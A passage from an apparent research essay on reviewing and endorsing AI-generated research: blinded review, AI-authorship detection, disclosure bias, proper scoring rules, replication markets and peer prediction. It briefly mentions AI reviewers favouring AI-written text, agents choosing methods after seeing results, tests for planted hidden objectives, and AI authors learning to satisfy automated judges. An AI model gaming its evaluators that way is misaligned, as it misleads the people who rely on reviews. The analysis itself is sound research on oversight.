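The reviewers suspected an AI when a proposal looked "too clean", cited nothing, set round-number timelines or listed irrelevant methods. They took the word "we", author-and-year citations and private jargon such as "donuts" as signs of a human. They applied these cues inconsistently, and one reviewer guessed "AI" partly because they had already guessed "human" twice. Better editing could remove some of the cues, but irrelevant methods and unrealistic timelines are faults in the proposal, so removing them would improve the work under review.

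The proposals received these average scores out of 5:

| Proposal written by | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers gave the AI proposals an average score of 3.51, almost the same as the human ones. They guessed each proposal's origin before scoring it, so their guesses could still have influenced the scores. The averages could be this close if the AI proposals were better and the reviewers marked them down for their origin. Results also differed widely between the eight projects, and the reviewers preferred the human proposal in five of them. The lower the human proposal scored, the larger the AI proposals' lead over it tended to be (correlation −0.95), partly because the lead is calculated by subtracting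 the human proposal's score.

Both AI reviewers identified the origin of all 32 proposals and scored the AI ones about a point higher. Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, but it doesn't seem to depend on recognising the proposals' origin. The gap was just as large when an AI reviewer scored the proposals before judging their origin. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67% of the AI proposals and still scored them half a point higher. Neither main reviewer favoured its own company's model. The gap was widest for clarity and structure, where the AI proposals scored close to 5, and much narrower for whether the methods suited the goal. The AI reviewers therefore appear to have rewarded a way of writing, which blinding doesn't remove. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so it isn't known whether the reviewers were wrong.

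People find it harder to tell whether an AI wrote an abstract. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 readers with machine learning expertise whether abstracts were human-written, AI-generated or human-written with AI edits. The readers were right 35 times out of 98, when guessing would give about 33. In an earlier survey, *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that 17 experienced conference reviewers also struggled to tell such texts apart. Akpinar and colleagues used a small 2024 model for the AI text, so the readers probably failed more because the abstracts were short than because the model wrote well. A full paper offers many more clues than an abstract or even a one-page proposal.

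Some of those clues are in a paper's structure, so changing its style doesn't remove them. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measures structural weaknesses, including in how a paper's sections refer to one another. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, the cross-reference measures alone identified 65% of AI-generated papers, compared with 24% for Binoculars, an existing detector. Human-written papers with more of these weaknesses also got lower review scores for soundness and contribution. Much of what reveals that an AI wrote a paper may therefore also be something reviewers should notice when judging its quality.

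Hiding a paper's origin may become even harder as reviewers use AI tools. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) found that language models could use a paper's title and abstract to narrow down which of five experts wrote it. The choice and framing of the problem were enough, even without stylistic or bibliographic clues. An AI system may also choose and frame problems in recognizable ways, and a reviewer can ask a model who wrote the paper.

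### How knowing the origin changes verdicts

How much blinding helps depends on how much a reviewer's verdict would change if they knew whether an AI produced the work. The cleanest evidence concerns AI reviewers. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, now requires every paper to include a statement on how its authors used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) changed only that statement in 150 submissions. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews with ratings from 0 to 10. Some of them reviewed the papers in more than one setting, and the table gives the range of average rating changes across all settings.

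| What the statement said AI did | Change in rating, compared with "no AI" |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Gave feedback on the research and helped with it | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planned and ran the experiments, with authors reviewing each step | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 |

None of the changes in the first three rows was statistically significant. Three of the six reviewers significantly marked down papers whose experiments an AI agent had planned and run, and all six marked down papers that an AI had produced alone. In a simulated conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers, disclosing an agent raised those three reviewers' rejection rates for otherwise accepted papers by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would have.

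Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit a human-written or AI-generated abstract for a hypothetical conference, and told some of them which kind it was. Other experts, who were never told the source, then voted to accept or reject the edited abstracts. Their decisions did not depend on the source, but because they were blinded to it, the result cannot show how disclosure would affect a review. The experiment does suggest that presentation influences blinded reviewers, since careful stylistic edits often went with a better chance of acceptance, especially when the editor knew that the abstract was AI-generated.

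Akpinar and colleagues came closer to testing disclosure, although their readers were not conducting a review. They told about half of their 69 readers whether a person or an AI had written each abstract and left the others to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, the guessing group trusted AI-generated abstracts slightly more than human-written ones (0.51 against 0.38). Those who knew the origin trusted the human-written ones more (0.78 against 0.54). Disclosure seems to have raised trust in both, but in human writing far more. The researchers did not directly test the differences between the two groups, and with so few readers these could be due to chance. The guessing group also wasn't properly blind, because the question about AI may have made its members suspicious. They thought AI had probably been involved even in the human-written abstracts.

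Real conference reviews provide more data but less control. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs, using word frequencies to detect AI-assisted text. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. To compare papers of similar quality, the researchers grouped them by one human reviewer's score and looked at the remaining reviews. Human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other papers in the weakest group, but made no distinction between the two in the strongest group.

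A reviewer who disliked AI-assisted text regardless of quality would have marked down the strong papers too. Perhaps signs of AI make reviewers harsher only when they have already found something wrong. Or the AI-assisted papers in the weakest group may have been worse than the others there in ways that one reviewer's score didn't capture.

Even perfect blinding would leave reviewers disagreeing. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) describes an experiment by Timothy Pleskac and colleagues on 530 conference submissions. At least three reviewers judged each submission with the authors' names visible, and at least three others judged it without them. Reviewers who saw the names favoured senior co-authors and rated Asian first authors lower than White ones. But differences between individual reviewers had by far the strongest effect, whether or not they saw the names.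 Neither form of review strongly predicted which submissions later did well as talks or publications.

In an experiment on hiding authors' names, fewer than half of the papers that one group of reviewers rated highest were also among the other group's highest. NeurIPS committees working under identical rules disagreed about as much, so the low overlap is not evidence that blinding has a large effect. Bias against AI work could be stronger than any bias the experiment measured. If the two biases are of similar size, an organiser would improve verdicts more by adding reviewers, which averages out noise, than by hiding whether an AI produced the work.

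### AI ideas before and after the experiments

Two linked studies by Si and colleagues show that blinded experts can favour AI ideas that turn out to be no better than human ones. In 2024, 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 49 to match. A third set contained AI ideas that Si picked by hand. The 79 expert reviewers wrote 298 blinded reviews. They gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the agent's own selection 5.64 and the hand-picked set 5.81. The AI ideas' lead in novelty held whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The overall scores of the human ideas and the agent's selection, 4.68 and 4.85, were too close to tell apart.

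In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 other researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea. They could adjust the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a four-page paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

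| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas. The human ideas scored higher afterwards on all four measures, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance, so it is safe to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their advantage.

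Reviewers of the original ideas often assumed that the method would work and paid little attention to how the experiments would test it. Once reviewers had results, they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and gains too small to matter. Changes made during the projects explain little of the drop. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions.

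Origin bias probably doesn't explain the AI ideas' early lead, because the reviewers apparently couldn't tell which ideas came from the AI. How the agent chose its ideas may explain more of it. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, most of them duplicates, and kept the ones that a language model ranked highest. The researchers had picked that model because it was the best they tried at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, so the AI ideas had already been selected for qualities reviewers like. The human experts each submitted a single idea, which on average they ranked only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

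The second set of scores draws on experiments that someone ran, though it isn't a direct measure of correctness either. Across individual ideas, the scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited blinded experts before execution tended to get lower excitement scores afterward. A reader could have learned very little about the result from an endorsement based on the first round.

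### Whether the origin is evidence

Some researchers think reviewers should judge the work on its merits before learning its origin, or without ever learning it. Leysen and colleagues ask whether a paper deserves a lower rating because a master's student, rather than the principal investigator, collected the data. They accept that reviewers may have reason to doubt experiments that an agent ran, but think reviewers should respond by examining the evidence, code and data more closely. The AI reviewers in their experiment lowered the rating without checking anything further. Hadan and colleagues also want guidelines to put research quality ahead of opinions about the tools. A practical concern is that authors will disclose less if disclosure lowers their ratings, which would make the agentic work that readers most need to know about the hardest to find.

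The opposing view is that reviewers who ignore a work's origin lose useful information. In Sharma and colleagues' data, AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest-rated, a ratio of 2.8. That is substantial evidence, but it may be partly circular. Human reviewers' scores determined the groups, so if reviewers dislike AI-assisted text, that dislike contributes to the ratio. Inexperienced authors may also rely more on AI. And the data cover AI help with the text of papers from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about research by a current agent.

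A better argument for revealing the origin is that AI errors differ in kind from human ones, as with the file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, reviewed agents' papers on subjects they had also written about, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa suspected that the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. The agent Nguyen reviewed had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Human beginners make both mistakes, so these cases are only modest evidence of a difference in kind. But revealing the origin would still let a reviewer who knows an agent's usual faults look for them.

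The two sides are partly talking about different uses of a paper's origin. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the paper can use that fact to adjust the score or to decide where to look for errors. Readers who know the origin have already lowered their own estimate, so if the endorser's score includes the same discount, they count the fact twice. But readers can't do the search themselves, and an endorser who catches more fatal errors because they know where to look gives a more informative endorsement. The merit-first side therefore seems right that the origin shouldn't affect the score, while its opponents seem right that reviewers should know it when they look for errors.

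### Scoring blind, then revealing the origin

A two-stage review can accommodate both views. In the first stage, the reviewer reads the blinded paper, scores it, gives a provisional verdict and then guesses whether an AI produced it. The organiser locks these answers. In the second stage, the organiser reveals the origin and hands over the statement on AI use and the logs, and the reviewer looks for faults typical of that kind of author. The reviewer may then change the verdict, but only by naming a specific fault in the work or showing that an earlier objection was mistaken, and not simply because an agent wrote the paper.

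Publishing reviewers' verdicts from before and after they learn a paper's origin would show how often that knowledge changed the outcome, and why. A second look will turn up errors even if the reviewer learns nothing new, so the organiser needs a comparison group to measure the effect properly. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, could recheck the paper before they learn its origin and again afterwards. Human papers should also be reviewed again after their origin is revealed. Otherwise AI papers would get an extra inspection, which could itself explain a higher count of errors in them.

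If the guess test shows that reviewers identify AI work as often as Liu and colleagues' reviewers did, many provisional scores from the first stage will already reflect the work's origin. Committing to a verdict may also make a reviewer reluctant to reverse it, particularly if a fluent paper has persuaded them. The organiser could assign the second stage to a different reviewer, who has no earlier verdict to defend and whose only job is to find what the first reviewer missed.

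## Endorsers who stake their reputation on forecasts

A reviewer who reads a paper blind can judge it fairly and still be wrong, and may never find out. The verdict "This work is sound" doesn't specify what result would prove the reviewer wrong or when anyone will check. In *Could gambling save science?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1995) argued that academic institutions tend to reward being popular rather than being right, and proposed markets in which scientists could formally stake their reputation on scientific questions. An endorser can do much the same without a market by publishing forecasts and a record of how they turned out.

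### Turning an endorsement into a forecast

A forecast that other people can score needs an event, a date, a probability and someone who decides whether the event happened. The event is usually the hardest part. "The method works" isn't an event, because an endorser and a critic could look at the same results and disagree about whether it had worked. These invented examples are more precise:

| Endorsement | Event to forecast | Who decides, and by when |
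|---|---|---|
| This training method reduces deception | On a named model ten times larger, the method achieves at least half of the reduction that the paper reports, on the same benchmark | An outside laboratory, within six months |
| This test detects hidden objectives | The test flags at least eight of ten models in which another team has planted a hidden objective, and at most one of ten ordinary models | The team that planted the objectives, within three months |
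| The reported result is accurate | A rerun of the deposited code gives the main result to within 2% | An auditor, within two weeks |

The endorser then gives each forecast a probability. They might give the rerun 97% and the larger model 60%, a difference that a signature can't express. They should also decide in advance how to score awkward cases. For example, if the larger model hardly ever deceives anyone even without the method, there is almost no deception to reduce, and it would be fairer to cancel the forecast than to count it as a miss.

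*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete rule for settling a forecast. The forecaster sees a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, and estimates the chance that training on the data will make the misbehaviour more common. The researchers then ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after training. Each question has one misaligned answer. The misbehaviour counts as more common if the model chooses the misaligned answers significantly more often after training and the increase is larger than harmless data would typically cause in the same model.

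Even a precise event can be a poor substitute for the claim that matters. Chen and colleagues used signals from their forecasting system to remove suspect examples from a real training set. The resulting models mostly gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in an audit of open-ended conversations they did little better than models trained on all the data. A reader would have learned little about the second result from a good forecast of the first. Some claims have no suitable event to forecast, and their endorsers need a different kind of scoring.

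### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score of a forecast is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

An endorser who believes that a result has a 70% chance of holding up can say so and expect a loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they claim certainty instead, they lose nothing when the result holds up and 1 when it doesn't, so they expect to lose 0.30. Retreating to 50% would cost them 0.25. In general, if the endorser believes the probability is *q* and says *p*,

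expected loss = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the endorser can't change. The second term is zero only when the endorser reports what they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some natural-looking formulas are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the same endorser would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best to exaggerate.

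An endorser needs both calibration and discrimination to get a good average score. They are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the results they rate at 70% hold up. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the results that hold up than to those that don't. Someone who knows that 60% of papers hold up and says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help readers tell which papers will hold up. If a calibrated endorser says 85% where the base rate is 60%, the odds that the result holds up rise from 1.5 to about 5.7, so the forecast is equivalent to an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 3.8.

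The reward for honesty is small, though. An endorser who believes 70% but reports 80% adds only 0.01 to their expected loss, so almost any other reason to report a different number will outweigh it.

### How reputation can undo the incentive

Contests can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster who competed with 30 others over five questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. Distortion helped because only the top three were rewarded, and although an unusual forecast is more likely to be wrong, few rivals share the credit when it is right. The advantage of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once the contest had about ten questions.

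Endorsers face a similar temptation even if nobody runs a contest. People may remember the one person who doubted a famous result that later proved wrong, and forget that person's ten false alarms. Contests also discourage forecasters from explaining their forecasts, since rivals can use the explanations. One of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on the platform Metaculus said they now commented less for this reason. An endorsement without reasons is much harder for other researchers to examine.

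Reputation can also pull forecasts towards what everyone already expects. *Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models experts who want to seem well informed and whose audience judges them by comparing what they said with what happened.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of papers hold up and half of all endorsers are skilled. A skilled endorser's private impression of a paper is right 90% of the time, and an unskilled endorser's is right 50% of the time. Nobody, including the endorsers, knows who is skilled. By Bayes' rule, an endorser with a good impression of a paper should forecast a 90% chance that it holds up. An endorser with a bad impression should still forecast 63%, because most papers hold up and impressions are often wrong.

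An endorser who honestly says 63% reveals that the paper made a bad impression. The paper will probably hold up anyway, and then the endorser looks unskilled. On average, readers would put the chance that the endorser is skilled at 34% after a forecast of 63%, and at 47% after a forecast of 90%. Everyone therefore says 90%, whatever they think of the paper, and readers who realise this should ignore the forecast. Endorsers would be honest if only 60% of papers held up, because a paper that made a bad impression would then probably fail. Such herding is most likely where endorsers' own judgement is weak compared with the general opinion of a field.

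If readers looked only at an endorser's average Brier score, they would remove that temptation but tempt the endorser to avoid uncertain papers. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average score is *p*(1 − *p*) should avoid every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. An endorser with an average of 0.16 should therefore avoid any paper with between a 20% and an 80% chance of holding up, though these are the papers on which readers most need help.

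Delayed rewards weaken the incentive further. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about American antitrust lawsuits. The forecaster explained that a "yes" could bring many points soon, but a "no" would take years to confirm, by which time the forecaster would probably no longer care about the score. Endorsers of a safety assessment could also stop caring, since they may have changed jobs before anyone learns whether they were right.

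Some scoring systems also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs when an event can only happen early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a fatal error in a paper within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The platform Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so the first two weeks made up the whole score if the error turned up but only a twenty-sixth of it otherwise. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who believed 10% would have got the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks. Dividing each day's score by the question's full planned length removes this incentive.

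### Remedies

Assigning papers to endorsers stops them from choosing only the easy ones. If an endorser may decline, the organiser can fill in a default forecast for each refused paper and include it in the average.

Scoring should also compare each endorser with someone who always forecasts the base rate. In a field where 95% of results hold up, an endorser who always says 95% gets an average Brier score of 0.0475 without reading anything. A colleague who scores 0.20 on papers with even odds of holding up looks much worse, but always saying 50% on those papers would have scored 0.25. The colleague therefore improved on the base-rate score by 20%, while the first endorser did not improve on it at all.

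The organiser should fix that base rate before anyone forecasts. Some platforms instead compare each person with the other forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen show that this rewards copying, because the average forecast scores at least as well as forecasters do on average. One of the two, who ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the median forecast without thinking. To prevent copying, endorsers should submit their forecasts before seeing anyone else's.

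Endorsers can be judged sooner if they forecast outcomes that arrive quickly, such as the result of rerunning a paper's code, which may take only hours. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, used language models to reanalyse 180 published studies and compare the results with the original findings. This approach could make such checks practical to run routinely.

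Only some forecasts need to be checked against an outcome. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) suggests collecting forecasts on many studies and replicating a random subset. If one forecast in ten is scored, every expected loss falls to a tenth, but an honest forecast still has the smallest expected loss. The paper also suggests using forecasts to choose which studies to replicate, such as those that seem least likely to hold up. That could be a good use of money, but endorsers could then avoid a check by giving a high probability, so some checks should stay random.

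A random audit can supply the outcome for scoring a forecast, but the endorser is then forecasting whether the paper will pass the audit. If a paper has a 70% chance of being correct and the auditor recognises half of all errors, the paper has an 85% chance of passing (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5). An honest endorser should forecast 85%, and a reader who takes that as the chance that the paper is correct will be too confident.

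The remaining difficulty is that an endorser with a good record on ten papers may just have been lucky. Suppose an endorser forecasts outcomes that happen half the time, always says 70% or 30%, and is perfectly calibrated. They expect to score 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, but on any single paper they either gain 0.16 or lose 0.24 relative to that baseline. It takes about 84 settled forecasts for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors.

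Sempere and Lawsen also suggest that contest organisers give out lottery tickets according to score instead of prizes for the top places, or keep the winners anonymous so that fame doesn't distort the forecasts. Endorsers can't be anonymous, so they will always have some reason to care how a forecast looks as well as whether it is accurate.

### Backing papers with bets

People who bet money on a forecast can lose money by distorting it. Harry Crane, who hosted a probability seminar at Rutgers University, proposed that authors offer a bet in support of each paper. They would define what counts as a replication attempt and as a success, put cash in escrow, and name the odds. A challenger would put up a matching stake, and someone would run the replication. The winner would take both stakes, minus the cost of the replication. Hanson describes and criticises the plan in the blog post *Bets As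 Signals of Article Quality*.

Under those terms, the authors lose money even when they are right unless the challenger's stake covers the cost of the replication. If a replication costs $2,000 and the authors offer odds of 9 to 1, the challenger must stake at least $2,000 and the authors at least $18,000. Few researchers could afford to stake that much on every paper, and rerunning an experiment on a large AI model could cost far more than $2,000.

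Hanson prefers an open market on whether a paper would replicate if someone tried, because authors can arrange for a friend to accept their bet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a small bet reflects doubt, poverty or a dislike of risk. Crane replies that authors know more about their papers than traders do, and that a market would let a mistaken consensus suppress surprising results. Hanson expects authors to trade in the market too, since the price would fall if they stayed out, and points out that peer review exists because readers want opinions from people other than the authors.

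Hanson suggests paying for the replications with an audit lottery, in which a small share of all bets goes towards a replication. If the market on a paper collects $200 this way and the replication costs $2,000, the organiser gambles the $200 and all the bets on a one-in-ten chance of multiplying the money by ten. If the gamble succeeds, the replication goes ahead. Otherwise, everyone loses their stake.

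Hanson also describes a simpler standard, under which a paper counts as reliable as long as someone offers to bet on it at 19 to 1, odds equivalent to a 5% chance of being wrong. This may suit AI-generated research best. An AI author has no savings to lose, so the endorser would have to make the offer, and readers would know who that person is and the minimum confidence they have in the paper. A market price doesn't identify such a person, though it would make a good base rate for scoring endorsers.

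Whoever writes the terms of a bet can make them so narrow that only an exact repetition counts. A post on ctwardy, the blog of Charles Twardy, who led a forecasting team in the SCORE programme, suggests looking at how much variation a researcher will accept. Researchers probably believe a finding is general if they will bet on a replication with different materials and participants. A researcher who can't name any design they would bet on may not believe the finding at all.

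### How well people forecast replications

These incentives are useful only if endorsers can predict which results will hold up. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from psychology and the social sciences, where forecasts have been checked against the results of large replication projects.

Dreber and colleagues let psychologists trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated, so the price could serve as a probability. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the study would replicate, the market was correct for 29 of 41 studies (71%). The same people's answers to a survey before trading were correct 58% of the time, and weighting those answers by self-rated expertise lowered that to 50%.

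SCORE, whose replications succeeded for about half of the papers tested, collected forecasts on a much larger scale. One forecasting team, Replication Markets, announced in *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random for testing. The other forecasting team, repliCATS, had group members privately estimate whether each claim would replicate, discuss it, and revise their estimates, which a formula then combined. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) report forecasts for 3,000 papers and could check the forecasts against 37 high-powered replications.

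Both teams reached a median AUC of 0.76. AUC, the area under the curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that the forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 20 percentage points to every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged, so a good AUC doesn't mean that the probabilities are right.

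Replication Markets correctly predicted whether claims would replicate for a median of 73% of the claims (range 68% to 76%), and repliCATS for a median of 68% (range 59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science's press release gives 76% and 78% because it uses each team's best-performing metric, and it appears to swap the two teams' figures. With only 37 replications, sampling error alone makes the 73% compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85%. If the forecasters were equally accurate on claims that did and didn't replicate, 73% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and 68% to 2.1.

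Later, smaller tests were less encouraging. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 and survey forecasts at 0.26, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in pooled earlier studies. Market prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. Earlier markets overestimated the replication rate by a similar amount. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and advise caution with so few studies, but they conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them.

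Expertise doesn't seem to improve forecasts much. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared 98 people experienced in evaluating research with 88 beginners, using the repliCATS method. On 29 claims with a high-powered replication, the beginners correctly predicted about 69% of the outcomes and the experienced group about 61%. On a finer measure of accuracy, the two groups were almost identical. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been correct about 66% of the time.

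Forecasters probably need a minimum level of knowledge, however. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, showed members of the public parts of 89 psychology papers, without the results sections. Their average forecast was above 50% for every paper, but only 36 of the 89 had replicated. Most of these readers followed the papers reasonably well and answered factual questions correctly, but this didn't help them identify the weak findings.

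*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid markets in which, in 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside software agents that had learned from 402 earlier replications. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the agents alone, and by average distance from the outcome they did so in four of six fields. But the published prices of both were barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The agents alone scored 0.249 and the hybrid scored 0.246. The agents alone priced all 30 claims between 61 and 76 cents on the dollar, so they predicted that every claim would replicate, and they were right 17 times. The hybrid market was right 16 times.

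Comparing each result with the best single answer to give every time shows how much the forecasters added:

| Forecasters | Studies | Correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues' market | 41 | 71% | 61% |
| COVID-19 preprints, beginners | 29 | 69% | 66% |
| COVID-19 preprints, experienced | 29 | 61% | 66% |
| Hybrid market | 30 | 53% | 57% |

Most of these figures also come from groups, whose members' errors partly cancel out. An endorser forecasts alone and will probably do worse than a market of similar people, unless the endorser reads the paper far more closely than the traders did.

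### Machine forecasters

A program that could reliably forecast replications would give every endorser a strong baseline to beat. SCORE funded three attempts to build one. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that the systems came modestly close to the distribution of human experts' judgements, which they were built to predict, but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science says that none of the three was consistently effective.

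The centre has since run a public competition for automated forecasts, which improved quickly. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, none of the ten teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25 on 132 claims. In the second round, teams could train on the first round's outcomes, and all 15 beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. The abstract of *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives a median AUC of 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second, still below the human forecasters' 0.76 on a different set of claims. The centre thinks automated forecasts would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be practical for assessing research.

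These systems may stop working well if AI authors can consult them, because the authors could learn to satisfy the systems just as they can learn to satisfy human judges. The outcome of a test is harder to influence this way, as long as someone independent runs it.

### What carries over to AI research

Endorsers of alignment research would often have to forecast something harder than a replication, such as whether a method that works on today's models will work on the next ones. The nearest comparison in the social sciences is a set of 22 tests of whether established theories held in a new setting. Surveys and markets were both right only 50% of the time in that case, according to the COVID-19 study.

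Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked AI researchers to judge which of two competing ideas had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas came from published papers, and a pair might be two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Five experts in the topic judged each of 45 pairs in natural language processing, spending about nine minutes apiece. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so they shared many wrong expectations. They were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea scored lower.

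A fine-tuned language model that could search earlier papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The 45 pairs were a difficult selection, and with so few, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63%. The experts also saw only descriptions of the ideas, whereas an endorser who has the finished paper, with its data and code, has much more evidence. But the result is a reason for caution about forecasts that go beyond the paper's experiments, because the endorser then has to rely on the same kind of intuition the experts used.

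Chen and colleagues' benchmark is the closest thing to a test of forecasting in alignment, although all of its forecasters are AI systems. It has over 5,000 questions. In the hardest part, forecasters must predict the behaviour of five stronger models after learning only from twelve weaker ones. Leading language models that read only the question and a sample of the data had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. The best system reached an AUC of 0.80. It had an AI rate how strongly and broadly the training data encouraged misbehaviour, then combined those ratings with the model's existing tendencies and how often that misbehaviour had emerged before.

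That system's Brier score of 0.134 is a real but moderate improvement on the base rate. The misbehaviour emerged in about 22% of the test cases, and a forecaster who knew that and said 22% every time would have scored 0.172, so the system did about 22% better. Its advantage looks larger when compared with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The result comes from one kind of training and from multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to the claims that a safety assessment depends on.

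AI research has a clear advantage over psychology because many of its outcomes can arrive within days. An endorser who signed two papers a week and had a result for each could collect 84 settled forecasts in under a year. But most of the quick outcomes would be reruns of existing code, and someone who forecasts those well may not know which methods will still work on a larger model. Endorsers should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of event, and readers should check the record that matches the claim they want to rely on.

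## Scoring endorsers when no outcome arrives

Some claims involve no event that an endorser could forecast. One endorser might vouch for the argument that a highly capable model would hide its real objectives during training, and another for the judgement that ten experiments together make scheming unlikely. No replication will settle either claim soon, and people may have to act on both long before anyone knows the answer. An organiser who wants to score these endorsements can compare them with little except other reviewers' opinions. Peer prediction is a method for making that comparison without simply rewarding agreement.

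### Turning one review into a forecast of another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for ratings of products, papers and proposals. They explain why simply rewarding agreement fails. If nearly all of a seller's customers are happy, a customer who has a bad experience still expects the next customer to have a good one, so earning points for agreeing with the next customer gives them a reason to hide the bad experience.

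Their numerical example works equally well with papers instead of products. Half of the papers are correct. A reviewer who reads carefully gets a favourable impression of 85% of the correct papers and 45% of the incorrect ones, so 65% of all impressions are favourable. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read the same paper separately.

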